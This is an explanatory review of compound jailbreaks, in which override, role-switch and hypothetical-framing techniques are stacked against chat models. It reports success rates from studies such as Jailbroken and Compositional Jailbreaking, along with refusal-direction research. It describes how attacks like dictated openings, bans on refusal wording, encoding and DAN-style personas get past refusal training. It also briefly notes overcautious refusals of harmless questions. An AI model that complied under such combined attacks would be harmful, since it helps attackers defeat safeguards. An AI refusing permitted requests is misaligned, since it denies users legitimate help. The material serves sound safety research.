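# Compound Jailbreaks: Why Models That Resist Single Attacks Can Fail When Attacks Are Combined

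## What compound jailbreaks are and how resistance to them is measured

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to comply with a request its safeguards should stop, such as one for help building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A compound jailbreak combines two or more techniques in one attempt. For example, an attacker might use a single message to tell the model that its rules no longer apply, give it a character to play, and present the request as part of a story. Developers and outside researchers mostly test models against one technique at a time, and they disagree about how well good results on these tests predict resistance to combined techniques.

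### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large collection, which does not teach it to refuse requests consistently. Developers teach this afterwards through refusal training. They mainly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. Developers then usually add adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the model to handle them properly. Almost every leading model has had some adversarial training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers. Developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so each new attack leads to another round of training. This procedure does not guarantee that a model trained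 separately against personas and fictional stories will also handle a persona inside a story.

Instructions also limit what a model will do. A company that builds a product on a chat model normally writes a system prompt, a standing text that sets the model's task and boundaries. Users can then type whatever they like, so the model needs an order of precedence. OpenAI sets one out in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) tells the model to obey users and developers except where an instruction falls into a category that calls for refusal or a safe version of the answer. OpenAI explained in a later post that each instruction has a level of authority, and that the model should follow the one with the higher level when two conflict. If a user asks for help making a bomb, hard safety boundaries come first. Developers can train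 a model to follow such a ranking. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists this training among the defences against attackers who tell a model to ignore its earlier instructions, but expresses doubt that any training will make models resist every jailbreak.

The remaining protection is outside the model. Companies run separate filters on what users send and on the model's answers before returning them. Some also monitor the model's written reasoning or its activations, the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. Together with refusal training, these checks form a system of layered safeguards. Most companies do not disclose how their checks fit together, so *Anyone Can Jailbreak* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reasons from a hypothetical pipeline of filters. Outside testers see only the final answer or refusal, so when a product refuses, they often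 cannot tell whether the model or a filter stopped the request.

### Override, role-switch and hypothetical framing

*Jailbroken* (2023), an early analysis of why safety training fails, defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to elicit an on-topic response to a restricted request by submitting a modified version of the request. A technique is one recognisable way of modifying the request. Of the dozens of techniques, three matter most here, and they differ in what the attacker wants the model to set aside.

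An override targets the order of precedence among a model's instructions. The attacker tries to make the model set aside earlier instructions by claiming that they no longer hold, or that the message comes from someone entitled to cancel them.

In a role-switch, the attacker asks the model to set aside its identity and adopt a persona, such as a criminal or an AI without restrictions. The attacker doesn't need to dispute the model's usual rules, because they supposedly don't apply to the persona.

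In hypothetical framing, the attacker presents a request as fiction, theory or supposition to persuade the model that answering will have no real consequences. This is false whenever the answer contains a procedure that would work just as well in reality.

People who improvise attacks often combine these techniques. For *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) had 48 master's students in Rome attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model, and labelled the techniques in each of the 1,364 resulting conversations. Most conversations received more than one label. Role play was the technique most often used in combination (331 occurrences), followed by telling the model to disregard its instructions or guidelines (244) and placing the request in a harmless-looking context such as academic research (240). The counts show that combining techniques takes no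 special expertise, although students working on a small model in two-hour sessions are a poor guide to what a determined attacker can achieve.

The boundary between one jailbreak technique and another is partly a matter of convention. For example, Giarrusso and colleagues classify DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a widely shared family of prompts, as a combination of fictional framing and elements that set the model's goals against one another. Mustafa and colleagues classify the same family only as fictional role play. One laboratory may therefore report a test of a single technique where another would report a compound attack, and anyone designing a benchmark taxonomy has to resolve this.

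### Combining, escalating and repeating

A compound jailbreak combines several attack techniques in one attempt. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, calls each technique a primitive and the combination a composite. Some of its primitives carry the harmful request and could be used as attacks on their own, while others, such as a persona or a false appeal to authority, only reinforce an attack.

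Applying two techniques does not always produce a compound jailbreak. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies pairs of rewriting steps to a harmful request, one after the other, and checks whether both are still recognisable in the final prompt. If the second step erases the first, the model receives a single-technique attack, and the result is not evidence about combinations.

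Escalation attacks work over several turns. The attacker opens with something harmless and moves towards the forbidden subject in small steps, so no single message has to look alarming. Bugnot and colleagues cite an escalation attack called Crescendo with a success rate of up to 98 per cent. That figure applies to long conversations, so it doesn't show whether combining two techniques in one message works better than using one. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) separates the two questions by considering only attacks that succeed in a single query, without conversation history.

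In some datasets, a compound attack can span more than one message. The Rome conversations contain 2.95 adversarial prompts on average, and the labels apply to whole conversations, so two techniques that Giarrusso and colleagues count as combined may have appeared in different messages. Timm and colleagues allow some of their composites a scripted follow-up message after the model's first answer. They still class these as static attacks because the wording is fixed in advance, whereas in an adaptive attack the attacker revises the wording in response to the model's answers.

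Repetition needs no change to the prompt at all. Chat models choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request on one occasion and comply with the identical request on the next. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate that an attack with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt (*p*) has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts (*K*). They also tested an older open model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 160 supposedly harmful requests without any jailbreak technique. They sampled 50 answers to each request at a setting that makes the output more random, and obtained at least one success on 83 per cent of the requests. An earlier study, using a different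 judge, had reported 31 per cent for a single plain attempt at the same requests. Many of the requests were barely harmful, so the 83 per cent exaggerates the danger, but the increase still suggests that repeated attempts can raise the measured success rate. A researcher who gave a compound attack fifty tries and each single technique one try could therefore report a large benefit from combining techniques where none existed.

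### How a test is run

The tester starts with a set of harmful requests, applies a technique to each, sends the altered requests to the model and collects the answers. A judge then decides for every answer whether the attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, a trained classifier or another language model. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of requests on which the attack obtained an answer that the judge considers harmful. In a simplified form of the notation that Chouldechova and colleagues use, with *n* requests *P*₁ to *P*ₙ, a technique *T*, a model *L* and a judge *J* that returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, it is

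ASR(*T*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *J*(*L*(*T*(*P*ᵢ)); *P*ᵢ)

The judge compares the answer with the original request *P*ᵢ, not the altered one. A technique that distorts the request until the model answers a different question should therefore score zero. A careful tester also runs the plain requests, because the model may comply with some of them without a jailbreak.

To measure resistance, Timm and colleagues assembled 360 requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical questions whose answers would be dangerous whatever the asker's purpose, and the other half make a harmful purpose clear. Three automated judges each score one aspect of the answer from 0 to 1: how fully it complies, whether it addresses the attacker's goal, and how much of a prepared checklist of harmful content it contains. An attack counts as successful only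 if the answer scores at least 0.75 on compliance, 0.75 on relevance, and 0.5 on the checklist.

Red-teamers on the FAR.AI staff also labelled 600 answers by hand. They were told to judge each answer by whether it gave usable details, not by its tone, so an answer that apologised and then supplied working details counted as a successful attack. The automated verdict matched the human one on 89 per cent of the answers. It missed real successes far more often than it reported false ones, so the measured success rates are probably too low.

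An isolated test applies one technique at a time and gives one attack success rate (ASR) for each pairing of model and attack. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) describes this as the usual way of summarising a model's resistance. The study kept the harmful request and the attack fixed while varying the context, for instance by giving the model a persona, and concluded that a single ASR from the default setting can mislead. The invented results below, for 100 requests with one attempt at each, show what isolated tests can miss about combined attacks.

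| What the tester applies | Requests on which the attack succeeds | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain request) | 0 of 100 | 0% |
| Override | 2 of 100 | 2% |
| Role-switch | 1 of 100 | 1% |
| Hypothetical framing | 3 of 100 | 3% |
| All three in one prompt | not tested | unknown |

A developer with these results could fairly call the model resistant to each technique. The three attacks, each tried separately, broke at least 3 different requests in total, if their successes overlap completely, and at most 6, if they do not overlap at all. Union coverage is the share of requests that at least one of several attacks breaks when each is tried separately.

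The last row could have any score from 0 to 100, whatever the scores above it, because the combined prompt is a new input that the model has not yet answered. The score might be 0, if a prompt containing many familiar tricks is easier to recognise as an attack. It might stay at 3, if only the hypothetical frame has any effect. It might be 60, if each technique weakens something that had been blocking the others. A developer needs evidence about how models and filters behave to choose among these possibilities.

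### The question in dispute

The question of whether a low ASR on each isolated test predicts a low ASR on the combination is easily confused with whether the combination does better than its parts. Bugnot and colleagues credit a pair of techniques with a real joint effect only if it succeeds more often than either technique alone. In the invented example, a rise from 3 per cent to 6 would meet that standard, but the model would still refuse 94 requests in 100. A developer worried about misuse wants to know how high the combined ASR is, and may not be troubled by such a small increase.

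Measured resistance also depends on whether "the combination" means a typical one or the worst one. Timm and colleagues call an attack a universal jailbreak when it works on at least 75 per cent of the requests in one of their five fields. If one combination in 1,000 meets that threshold and the other 999 fail, the average success rate is low, but an attacker can keep reusing the one that works.

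Researchers and developers disagree about how well a model's resistance to single attacks predicts its resistance to combined ones. Some argue that combining techniques intensifies the conflict between the model's objectives of following instructions and refusing harm, so its safety behaviour gives way, and low success rates for single attacks make it look safer than it is. Others argue that most combinations work no better than their strongest technique and some work worse, so success rates for single attacks would be a fair guide to most combinations. A third view is that layered safeguards decide the outcome, because a combination that defeats the model's own refusal training must still get its request and its answer past separate checks.

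## The view that safety training gives way under several pressures at once

People who expect combined attacks to succeed where single ones fail point to two limits of refusal training. It has to compete with other things the model has learned, and it covers only the kinds of input the developer thought to include.

### Two explanations from 2023

The argument goes back to *Jailbroken*, in which Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley tried to explain why jailbreaks kept working on GPT-4 and other chat models of early 2023. They proposed competing objectives and mismatched generalisation as the two causes.

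Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. One answer usually satisfies all three aims, but an attacker can write a prompt for which no answer does, because a refusal would break an instruction or be an improbable continuation of the text. One attack in the study told the model to begin its answer with a cheerful opening. The model complies because the opening looks harmless and developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions. A refusal would then be an odd continuation, so the model goes on to answer. This attack worked on 22 per cent of harmful requests to GPT-4, but on only 6 per cent when the researchers replaced the opening with a plain greeting. Another attack told the model not to use the usual wording of refusals. It worked on 25 per cent of requests, and on none when the researchers reversed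 its rules. The effect therefore depended on the content of the added instructions.

Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining uses a far larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so a model picks up abilities that its safety training never covered. The study's clearest example is Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 was more vulnerable than the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo because it could read requests in this form. It complied with 34 per cent of the harmful ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly could not understand them, complied with 3 per cent, the same as its rate for plain requests.

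The Berkeley researchers doubted that larger models would solve either problem. OpenAI based GPT-4 on InstructGPT, whose training objective included terms that kept the model close to its pretrained version and rewarded it for predicting ordinary text. Safety therefore had to compete with those terms during safety training. More capable models also have more abilities for safety training to cover. The researchers could not inspect GPT-4 or Claude, however, and called their confirmation of the two causes indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for such failures are insufficiently understood.

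### Combined attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3

*Jailbroken* also compared combined attacks with the individual attacks in them. The researchers took 32 requests, half from OpenAI's adversarial testing and half adapted from Anthropic's, and collected one answer to each request under each of 30 conditions, including the plain request with no attack. They set the models to always choose the most probable word, which removes most of the randomness. They labelled every answer by hand as a refusal, a harmful answer on the topic, or unclear.

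| What the researchers applied | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain request) | 3% | 0% |
| Dictated opening | 22% | 0% |
| Ban on refusal wording | 25% | 16% |
| Encoding | 34% | 38% |
| These three together | 56% | 66% |
| The three plus rules on style | 69% | 84% |
| All of these plus a website format | 94% | 81% |

The researchers then tried the largest combination on 317 requests they had not seen while designing the attacks. It worked on 93 per cent of them with GPT-4 and 87 per cent with Claude v1.3, so its success was not limited to the original 32.

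The Claude results support this view better than the GPT-4 results do. On Claude, the three basic techniques succeeded on 0, 5 and 12 of the 32 requests when used alone, so between them they succeeded on at most 17 different requests. The combination succeeded on 21, including at least four on which every technique had failed alone. The GPT-4 results don't support the same conclusion, because the techniques succeeded on 7, 8 and 11 requests alone and 18 in combination. If their successes were independent, an attacker who tried them one after another would succeed on about 62 per cent of requests, slightly more than the combination's 56 per cent.

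Neither model was resistant to single techniques, which limits what the study can show about models that are. Some of its combinations also failed outright. One popular role-play prompt, which combined an immoral persona with instructions on how to answer, worked on 75 per cent of the requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude v1.3. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude against harmful role play, and under this prompt the model refused even a harmless question about a mythical creature. A similar role-play combination worked on none of the requests with GPT-4 and on 66 per cent with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The encoded combinations in the table worked better on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where they succeeded on 3 per cent of requests or fewer because the model could not decode them.

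*Jailbroken* nonetheless suggests that combinations of simple attacks may be the hardest to defend against, because there are so many of them. Experienced attackers do build them. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, ranging from single mechanisms to combinations of several, and most came from expert testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Timm and colleagues also say that attackers usually assemble a jailbreak from several techniques. Among the student attacks in Rome, Giarrusso and colleagues counted 7 successes in 22 uses (32 per cent) of DAN, the family of prompts that mixes fiction with conflicting goals. Overall, conversations labelled with fiction or impersonation succeeded 15.1 per cent of the time, and those labelled with goal conflict 11.9 per cent.

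None of this evidence separates the effect of combining techniques from the effect of the attacker's skill. A skilled attacker may both write stronger prompts and use more techniques in them. The sample of 22 cases is also small. Bugnot and colleagues point out that earlier researchers mainly combined techniques to find more successful attacks, without measuring how the techniques affected one another.

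### Why an override, a persona and a story might add up

A model might refuse a request because a standing instruction forbids the answer, because the assistant character it has learned to play would decline, or because the answer could do harm. An attacker can weaken each reason separately, with an override that undermines the instruction's authority, a persona that replaces the character, or a fictional frame that makes the answer seem harmless. If any one of these reasons is enough for a refusal, an attack that weakens only one will usually fail because the other two remain. Tests of each attack alone would then correctly show low success rates, even though a prompt that combined all three could still work.

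This account is an inference from the two causes in *Jailbroken*. The study did not test these three techniques both separately and together. The nearest equivalent is the role-play prompt that scored 75 per cent and zero, but the study gives no separate results for the parts of that prompt.

Safety training may also fail against combined attacks if each training example contains only one technique. Suppose a developer trains a model on overrides, personas and fictional frames separately. The model could learn a general rule to judge a request by what the answer would contain, however the request is framed. It could also learn three narrower habits, each tied to how one technique usually looks. Either way, it would pass tests of the individual techniques. But a prompt that combines them, such as one with a persona in a story who says earlier instructions no longer apply, may not resemble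 any of the training examples, and only a model that had learned the general rule would be sure to refuse.

Developers cannot train a model against every combination of jailbreak techniques. Thirty techniques make 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, not counting variations in wording or order. This would matter little if training on some combinations taught a model to handle the rest, but counting the combinations doesn't show whether it does.

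Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) add the idea of overload in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*. They argue that training a model on which instructions take precedence prepares it for a user who contradicts the system prompt. A compound attack can avoid any contradiction and give the model several demanding tasks at once, which they say use up the reasoning it would otherwise use for safety. They tested gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, with 70 requests in seven categories of harm. Their three techniques were a comparison of good and bad answers presented as teaching material, an expert persona, and a demand that the model assess its own answer. The success rate was 14.3 per cent for the comparison alone and 71.4 per cent for all three techniques together.

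The rise is large, but the evidence is limited. Each reported rate is the number of categories, out of seven, in which the attack succeeded, so the rise is from one category to five. Shida and colleagues give no separate result for the persona or the self-assessment. One pair of techniques scored as high as all three together, so the third added nothing to that pair. The researchers also did not measure overload. A model that became more likely to comply with each added technique could produce the same figures without reaching any limit on its reasoning.

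### A threshold model

A small calculation shows how low success rates for single techniques can go with a high rate for the combination. It uses log-odds. If *p* is the probability that a model complies with a request, the log-odds of compliance are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). They are zero when *p* is 50 per cent, negative when refusal is more likely, and positive when compliance is. Suppose that a plain harmful request has log-odds of −6 and that every technique adds 2. With *k* techniques in the prompt,

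*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(6 − 2*k*))

| Techniques in the prompt | Log-odds of compliance | Probability of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.25% |
| 1 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 2 | −2 | 11.9% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 88.1% |

If three techniques each succeed 1.8 per cent of the time and their outcomes are independent, an attacker who tries them separately has about a 5.3 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − (1 − 0.018)³). When the same three techniques are combined in one prompt, the attack succeeds half the time.

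In this model, the techniques do not interact on the log-odds scale. Each adds 2 to the log-odds of compliance whatever else is in the prompt, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. The probability of compliance climbs steeply only because the curve is flat near zero and steep in the middle, so the first technique adds about 1.6 percentage points and the third adds 38. A language model that starts far below the threshold can therefore fail sharply even if every technique moves it the same distance towards the threshold, although someone who looked only at success rates would call this synergy.

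The figures of −6 and 2 are illustrative and were not measured on a real model, but it is reasonable to treat compliance as probabilistic. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, sampled ten answers to each adversarial prompt in a large set. For nearly one prompt in five, the judge's scores ranged from 0 (a safe or irrelevant answer) to 1 (a fully harmful one). The scores for most of the other prompts varied little or not at all, as one would expect of prompts far from the threshold on either side.

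The prediction for a combination depends heavily on a number that isolated tests rarely pin down. If effects add up on the log-odds scale, then

log-odds(all three) = sum of the three single log-odds − 2 × log-odds(plain request)

If each of the three techniques still succeeds 1.8 per cent of the time on its own, the predicted rate for the combination depends on how often plain requests succeed. At a plain-request rate of 0.25 per cent, the combination reaches 50 per cent. At 1 per cent, each technique adds little, and the combination reaches only 5.7 per cent. At 0.01 per cent, each technique must have a strong effect to reach 1.8 per cent, and the combination reaches 99.8 per cent. A tester who sends 100 plain requests could easily record no successes in any of these cases. Even if the model is correct, then, low scores for the three techniques and a zero for plain requests are compatible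 with almost any result for the combination.

To refute the model, a researcher needs success rates for the plain requests, each technique alone, each pair and all three together, measured on the same requests with the same number of attempts. The model's predictions for the pairs and the triple are calculated from the plain and single-technique rates. The model is wrong if the combination succeeds on 3 per cent of requests when the sum predicts 50 per cent. It is also wrong if a technique raises the success rate in some prompts and lowers it in others, because the technique's contribution would then depend on what else is in the prompt.

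### How the model fares against the 2023 results

In the GPT-4 results in *Jailbroken*, a combination of three basic techniques succeeded less often than a rough calculation from their separate effects predicts. The plain request succeeded once in 32, and the three techniques used alone succeeded 7, 8 and 11 times. Adding their effects on the log-odds scale predicts a success rate of about 98 per cent for the combination, but the observed rate was 56 per cent. Counting every unclear answer as a success would raise the observed rate only to 66 per cent. The prediction would match the observed 56 per cent if plain requests succeeded about 16 per cent of the time, but one success in 32 makes a rate that high unlikely.

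One plausible explanation is that the combined techniques overlap. Dictating the opening of an answer and banning the wording of refusals both make it hard for the model to begin a refusal, so the second adds less when the first is already in place. If so, the view would still hold in a narrower form, in which combining techniques strengthens an attack much more when they weaken different reasons for refusing than when they weaken the same one.

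A smaller comparison in the study had the opposite result. The encoding attack combined an encoded request with an instruction to answer in the same encoding. With GPT-4, encoding the request alone succeeded 9 per cent of the time and the instruction alone 6 per cent. These rates predict 18 per cent for the two together, but the observed rate was 34 per cent. The study used 32 requests, so this is a difference between about 6 successes and 11, and chance could account for much of it.

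The pattern of which requests succeeded is also hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the model. If each technique moved every request by the same amount, the weaker attacks would fail on every request that the strongest attack failed on. The strongest attack on Claude v1.3 succeeded on 27 of the 32 requests, but each of the remaining five succeeded with at least one other attack. A technique's strength clearly varies with the request, and neither an average success rate nor any other single number per technique can describe that variation.

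### Evidence from inside the models

If several techniques really push a model towards the same threshold, researchers might be able to find the quantity they push on. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a candidate in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

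*r* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The result is a direction, *r*, in the space of activations. The component of a prompt's activations along *r* measures how strongly the model is disposed to refuse the prompt. Removing this component made the models answer many harmful requests that they would otherwise have refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

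A single refusal signal would fit the threshold model, because a persona and a fictional frame could each lower it a little and together lower it enough. But Arditi and colleagues examined how only one prompt-based attack affected the signal, and only on the smallest of their 13 models. The attack was a meaningless-looking string produced by an optimisation procedure. It cut the refusal signal on harmful requests to about the level of harmless ones, while a random string of the same length left it high. It also shifted the attention of the components that contribute most to the signal from the request to the string. The researchers did not combine the string with other attacks, or test whether an override, a persona and a story lower the same signal and whether their effects add up.

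Researchers still use the method. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, applies it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. But other findings complicate the idea of a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews work from 2025 by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal, and work by Zhao and colleagues, who separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. Under some jailbreaks, a model stops refusing even though its activations still mark the request as harmful. Combined techniques might therefore act at different points. For example, a story might make a request register as less harmful, while a persona weakens the step from harmfulness to refusal. This explanation is still a conjecture.

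*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 types of refusal, including refusals for safety or lack of ability and replies to requests that are too vague. Each type has its own direction, and the safety-related ones are the most similar to one another. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions produces much the same trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals. Several reasons for refusing therefore seem to feed a shared mechanism, which is roughly what would have to be true for the view to hold. However, the paper classifies refusals by their grounds, which reveals little about how a particular jailbreak technique gets past them.

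Angell and colleagues studied when a jailbreak that works on one model will also work on another. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests on 20 open models. To measure how similar two models are, they ran both on the same 10,000 harmless prompts and checked how often the same prompts lay close together in both models' activations. Strong jailbreaks transferred more reliably between similar models, and no highly similar pair showed weak transfer.

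Angell and colleagues then deliberately made models more alike by training one model on another's answers to harmless instructions. They mixed in some of the first model's own refusals to keep its safeguards working. In three such pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the retrained model worked better on the other model than before, although the training had included none of the other model's answers to harmful requests. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text, and that gaps in safety training cannot be the whole explanation.

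Their finding complicates the case for mismatched generalisation but does not rule it out, because two models can represent prompts in the same way and the safety training of both can still miss the same regions of that shared space. The study's 33 strategies include several of the composites from *Jailbroken*, but Angell and colleagues do not report separate results for them or compare them with their component attacks.

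### The precedent in image classifiers

Image recognition researchers met a related problem before chat models existed. Slight changes to a photograph's pixels can make a classifier mislabel it, so developers train classifiers on altered images. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tested how well this training carries over to other kinds of alteration. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, a classifier trained against faint noise across the whole image kept 71.0 per cent accuracy under that noise. The training gave little protection against small rotations or shifts of the picture, and accuracy fell to 8.7 per cent when the attacker could choose between these and the noise.

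Training on both kinds of alteration brought accuracy back up to 65.7 per cent against an attacker who picks the worse of the two for each image. Tramèr and Boneh then let the attacker blend them, using a share of the permitted noise and the remaining share of the permitted rotation. Accuracy fell to 56.0 per cent, and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it fell from 83.8 to 62.6 per cent. The classifiers had trained on each kind of attack separately, but mixtures of the same total strength still exposed weaknesses that neither kind exposed alone. This is the closest precedent for a model that resists each attack in isolation but fails when they are combined.

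Mixing two kinds of noise helped the attacker little, reducing accuracy on CIFAR10 only from 61.1 to 58.0 per cent. Tramèr and Boneh consider such a mix no stronger than letting the attacker choose either one. They proved that this holds exactly for linear classifiers, but that combining noise with rotation can be strictly stronger than choosing between them, even for those classifiers. It seems to matter whether the alterations differ in kind, as it would for jailbreak techniques that weaken different reasons for refusing.

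The comparison with language models has limits. Researchers can measure the strength of an image attack, so they can hold the total constant while changing the mixture. Personas and fictional frames have no such unit, and a compound jailbreak normally uses each technique at full strength. Image attackers also search for the worst alteration of each picture, while many jailbreaks are fixed texts that attackers reuse. Most importantly, jailbreak techniques consist of readable language, so an extra technique in a prompt can give a language model a sign that someone is attacking it, which a rotated photograph does not give a classifier. The blanket refusals of Claude v1.3 under a role-play prompt suggest that developers can train a model to act on that sign.

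## The view that combining techniques seldom helps an attacker

Adding a second jailbreak technique may not help the first, and may even interfere with it. *Compositional Jailbreaking* provides the main evidence that this is the usual outcome. Bugnot and colleagues tested every ordered pair from a set of 12 techniques and found that few pairs worked better than either technique alone.

### A test of 132 pairs

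The researchers wrote each technique as instructions for a language model, which used them to rewrite harmful requests. One technique placed the request in a story, another gave the target model a persona, and others translated the request or scattered symbols through it. The second technique in a pair rewrites the output of the first, so the order matters and the 12 techniques make 12 × 11 = 132 pairs. The researchers ran each pair on the 520 requests in AdvBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, and sent the results to deepseek-chat, gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4-turbo.

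These models were old when the paper appeared in May 2026. Bugnot and colleagues chose them because they refuse most direct requests for harm, but some weak techniques still work on them. If a model blocks everything, every pair scores zero and the researcher learns nothing about how techniques interact. The choice suits that purpose but leaves open how pairs perform against newer models.

A pair of techniques counted as a success only if both remained recognisable in the final prompt (completeness) and the pair succeeded more often than either technique alone (validity). Language-model classifiers checked completeness and agreed with the researchers' labels 91.67 per cent of the time on a test set of 266 prompts. Each pair requires two verdicts, one per technique, so if the errors are independent, the classifiers get both right for only about 84 per cent of prompts.

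For techniques *A* and *B* applied in that order, the test of validity is

ASR(*A* then *B*, complete prompts only) > max(ASR(*A*), ASR(*B*))

An answer counted towards the attack success rate only if one classifier labelled it unsafe and another labelled it as fulfilling the original request. This excluded answers that were objectionable but useless to the attacker.

Some pairs almost never produced a complete prompt, so their success rates would have been based on only a few cases. For each target model, the researchers therefore excluded every pair that produced fewer complete prompts than the median, which was 134 out of 520 for deepseek-chat.

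Depending on the model, between 5 and 14 per cent of the 132 pairs met both conditions, or roughly 7 to 18 pairs. The researchers had already set aside about half of the 132, so the range is about 10 to 28 per cent of the pairs they tested for a gain. No pair improved on both of its techniques on all three models. Bugnot and colleagues conclude that these models resist simple two-step combinations fairly well, but that each has a few weaknesses of its own.

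### Single techniques and the dominant one

The 12 techniques differed enormously in strength when the researchers applied them alone. They include two kinds of override, one that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and one that claims special privileges.

| Technique used alone | deepseek-chat | gpt-3.5-turbo | gpt-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override (ignore instructions) | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
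| Override (special privileges) | 12.9% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Role-switch | 8.3% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Hypothetical framing (a story) | 63.1% | 69.9% | 46.6% |
| Average of all 12 techniques | 11.9% | 14.8% | 7.0% |

These differences make it easy to mistake the effect of one technique for the effect of a combination. Suppose a role-switch followed by a story succeeded on 30 per cent (an invented figure) of requests to gpt-4-turbo. A researcher who started from the role-switch would see the success rate rise from 1.7 to 30 per cent and might conclude that the two techniques reinforce each other. But the story alone succeeds 46.6 per cent of the time, so adding the role-switch would have lowered the success rate by about 17 percentage points.

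Bugnot and colleagues found this pattern when they applied the story second. Several such pairs succeeded far more often than their first technique alone, but the pairs consistently succeeded less often than the story alone. Putting the story first generally lowered the success rate further. The researchers conclude that most of the apparent gains over a weaker technique came from the strength of a dominant second one.

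The paper is not fully consistent on this point. One of its tables marks a gain on all three models for a pair that ends with the story, and its discussion gives the same pair in reverse order as an example of real synergy. The table may mark gains over the first technique only, which would remove the first conflict, but this is unclear from the caption.

A dominant technique also cannot explain most of the failures. The story appears in only 22 of the 132 pairs. In the other 110, the better technique never exceeded 13.9 per cent on gpt-4-turbo when used alone. A pair made of a role-switch and an order to ignore instructions had to beat only 1.7 per cent. If so few pairs beat even these low rates, something besides the story's strength must have caused the failures.

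The student attacks in Rome modestly support the dominant-technique explanation. The most successful pair of techniques that Giarrusso and colleagues found there worked in 6 of 20 conversations (30 per cent). One of the two, dictating the opening of the model's answer, succeeded in 31.1 per cent of all the combined attacks in which students used it. The second technique therefore made no visible difference, although a moderate effect in either direction could easily go unnoticed in 20 conversations.

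### Why combinations might fail

The best-documented reason that combining techniques seldom helps is that one rewriting step erases another. When Bugnot and colleagues first scattered symbols through a request, the second step usually removed them or failed to make its own change, and most of these pairs produced no complete prompts. Encoding a request and then paraphrasing it also tended to destroy one of the two changes. Techniques that altered the argument around the request survived much better. One that gave the model false information about what is ethical remained recognisable alongside its partner in about 420 of the 520 prompts on average.

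The researchers also report that roughly half of all pairs failed to preserve both techniques. That figure is not very informative, because a cutoff at the median excludes about half the pairs whatever the data. The evidence of erasure comes from the raw counts, which show that it depends heavily on which technique comes first.

Erasure cannot explain why some pairs failed with both techniques intact. Bugnot and colleagues single out the order to ignore instructions, combined with translation, encoding, paraphrasing or scattered symbols. Both techniques remained intact in an average of 338 prompts, but these combinations succeeded only 0.76 per cent of the time. Used alone, the four partner techniques succeeded about 5 per cent of the time on average across the three models, mostly because of translation and encoding on gpt-3.5-turbo. Adding the order to ignore instructions seems to have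 weakened them.

One possible reason is that two rounds of rewriting garble the request until the model can no longer identify what the attacker wants. The study doesn't measure this directly. Its success rate combines verdicts on harm and relevance, so a failed attempt could be a refusal or a confused answer to a different question.

There is evidence that a jailbreak can make the answers it obtains less accurate. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured how accurately models answered questions after a jailbreak had got past their refusals. On school-level mathematics problems, accuracy fell by up to 91 per cent under PAIR, an attack in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request. Attacks that succeeded more often did not reliably reduce accuracy more or less than others. However, the paper tested whole attacks and did not compare combined techniques with the same techniques used separately.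 The problem may also be fading, since *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found that the most advanced models of 2026 remained capable after being jailbroken.

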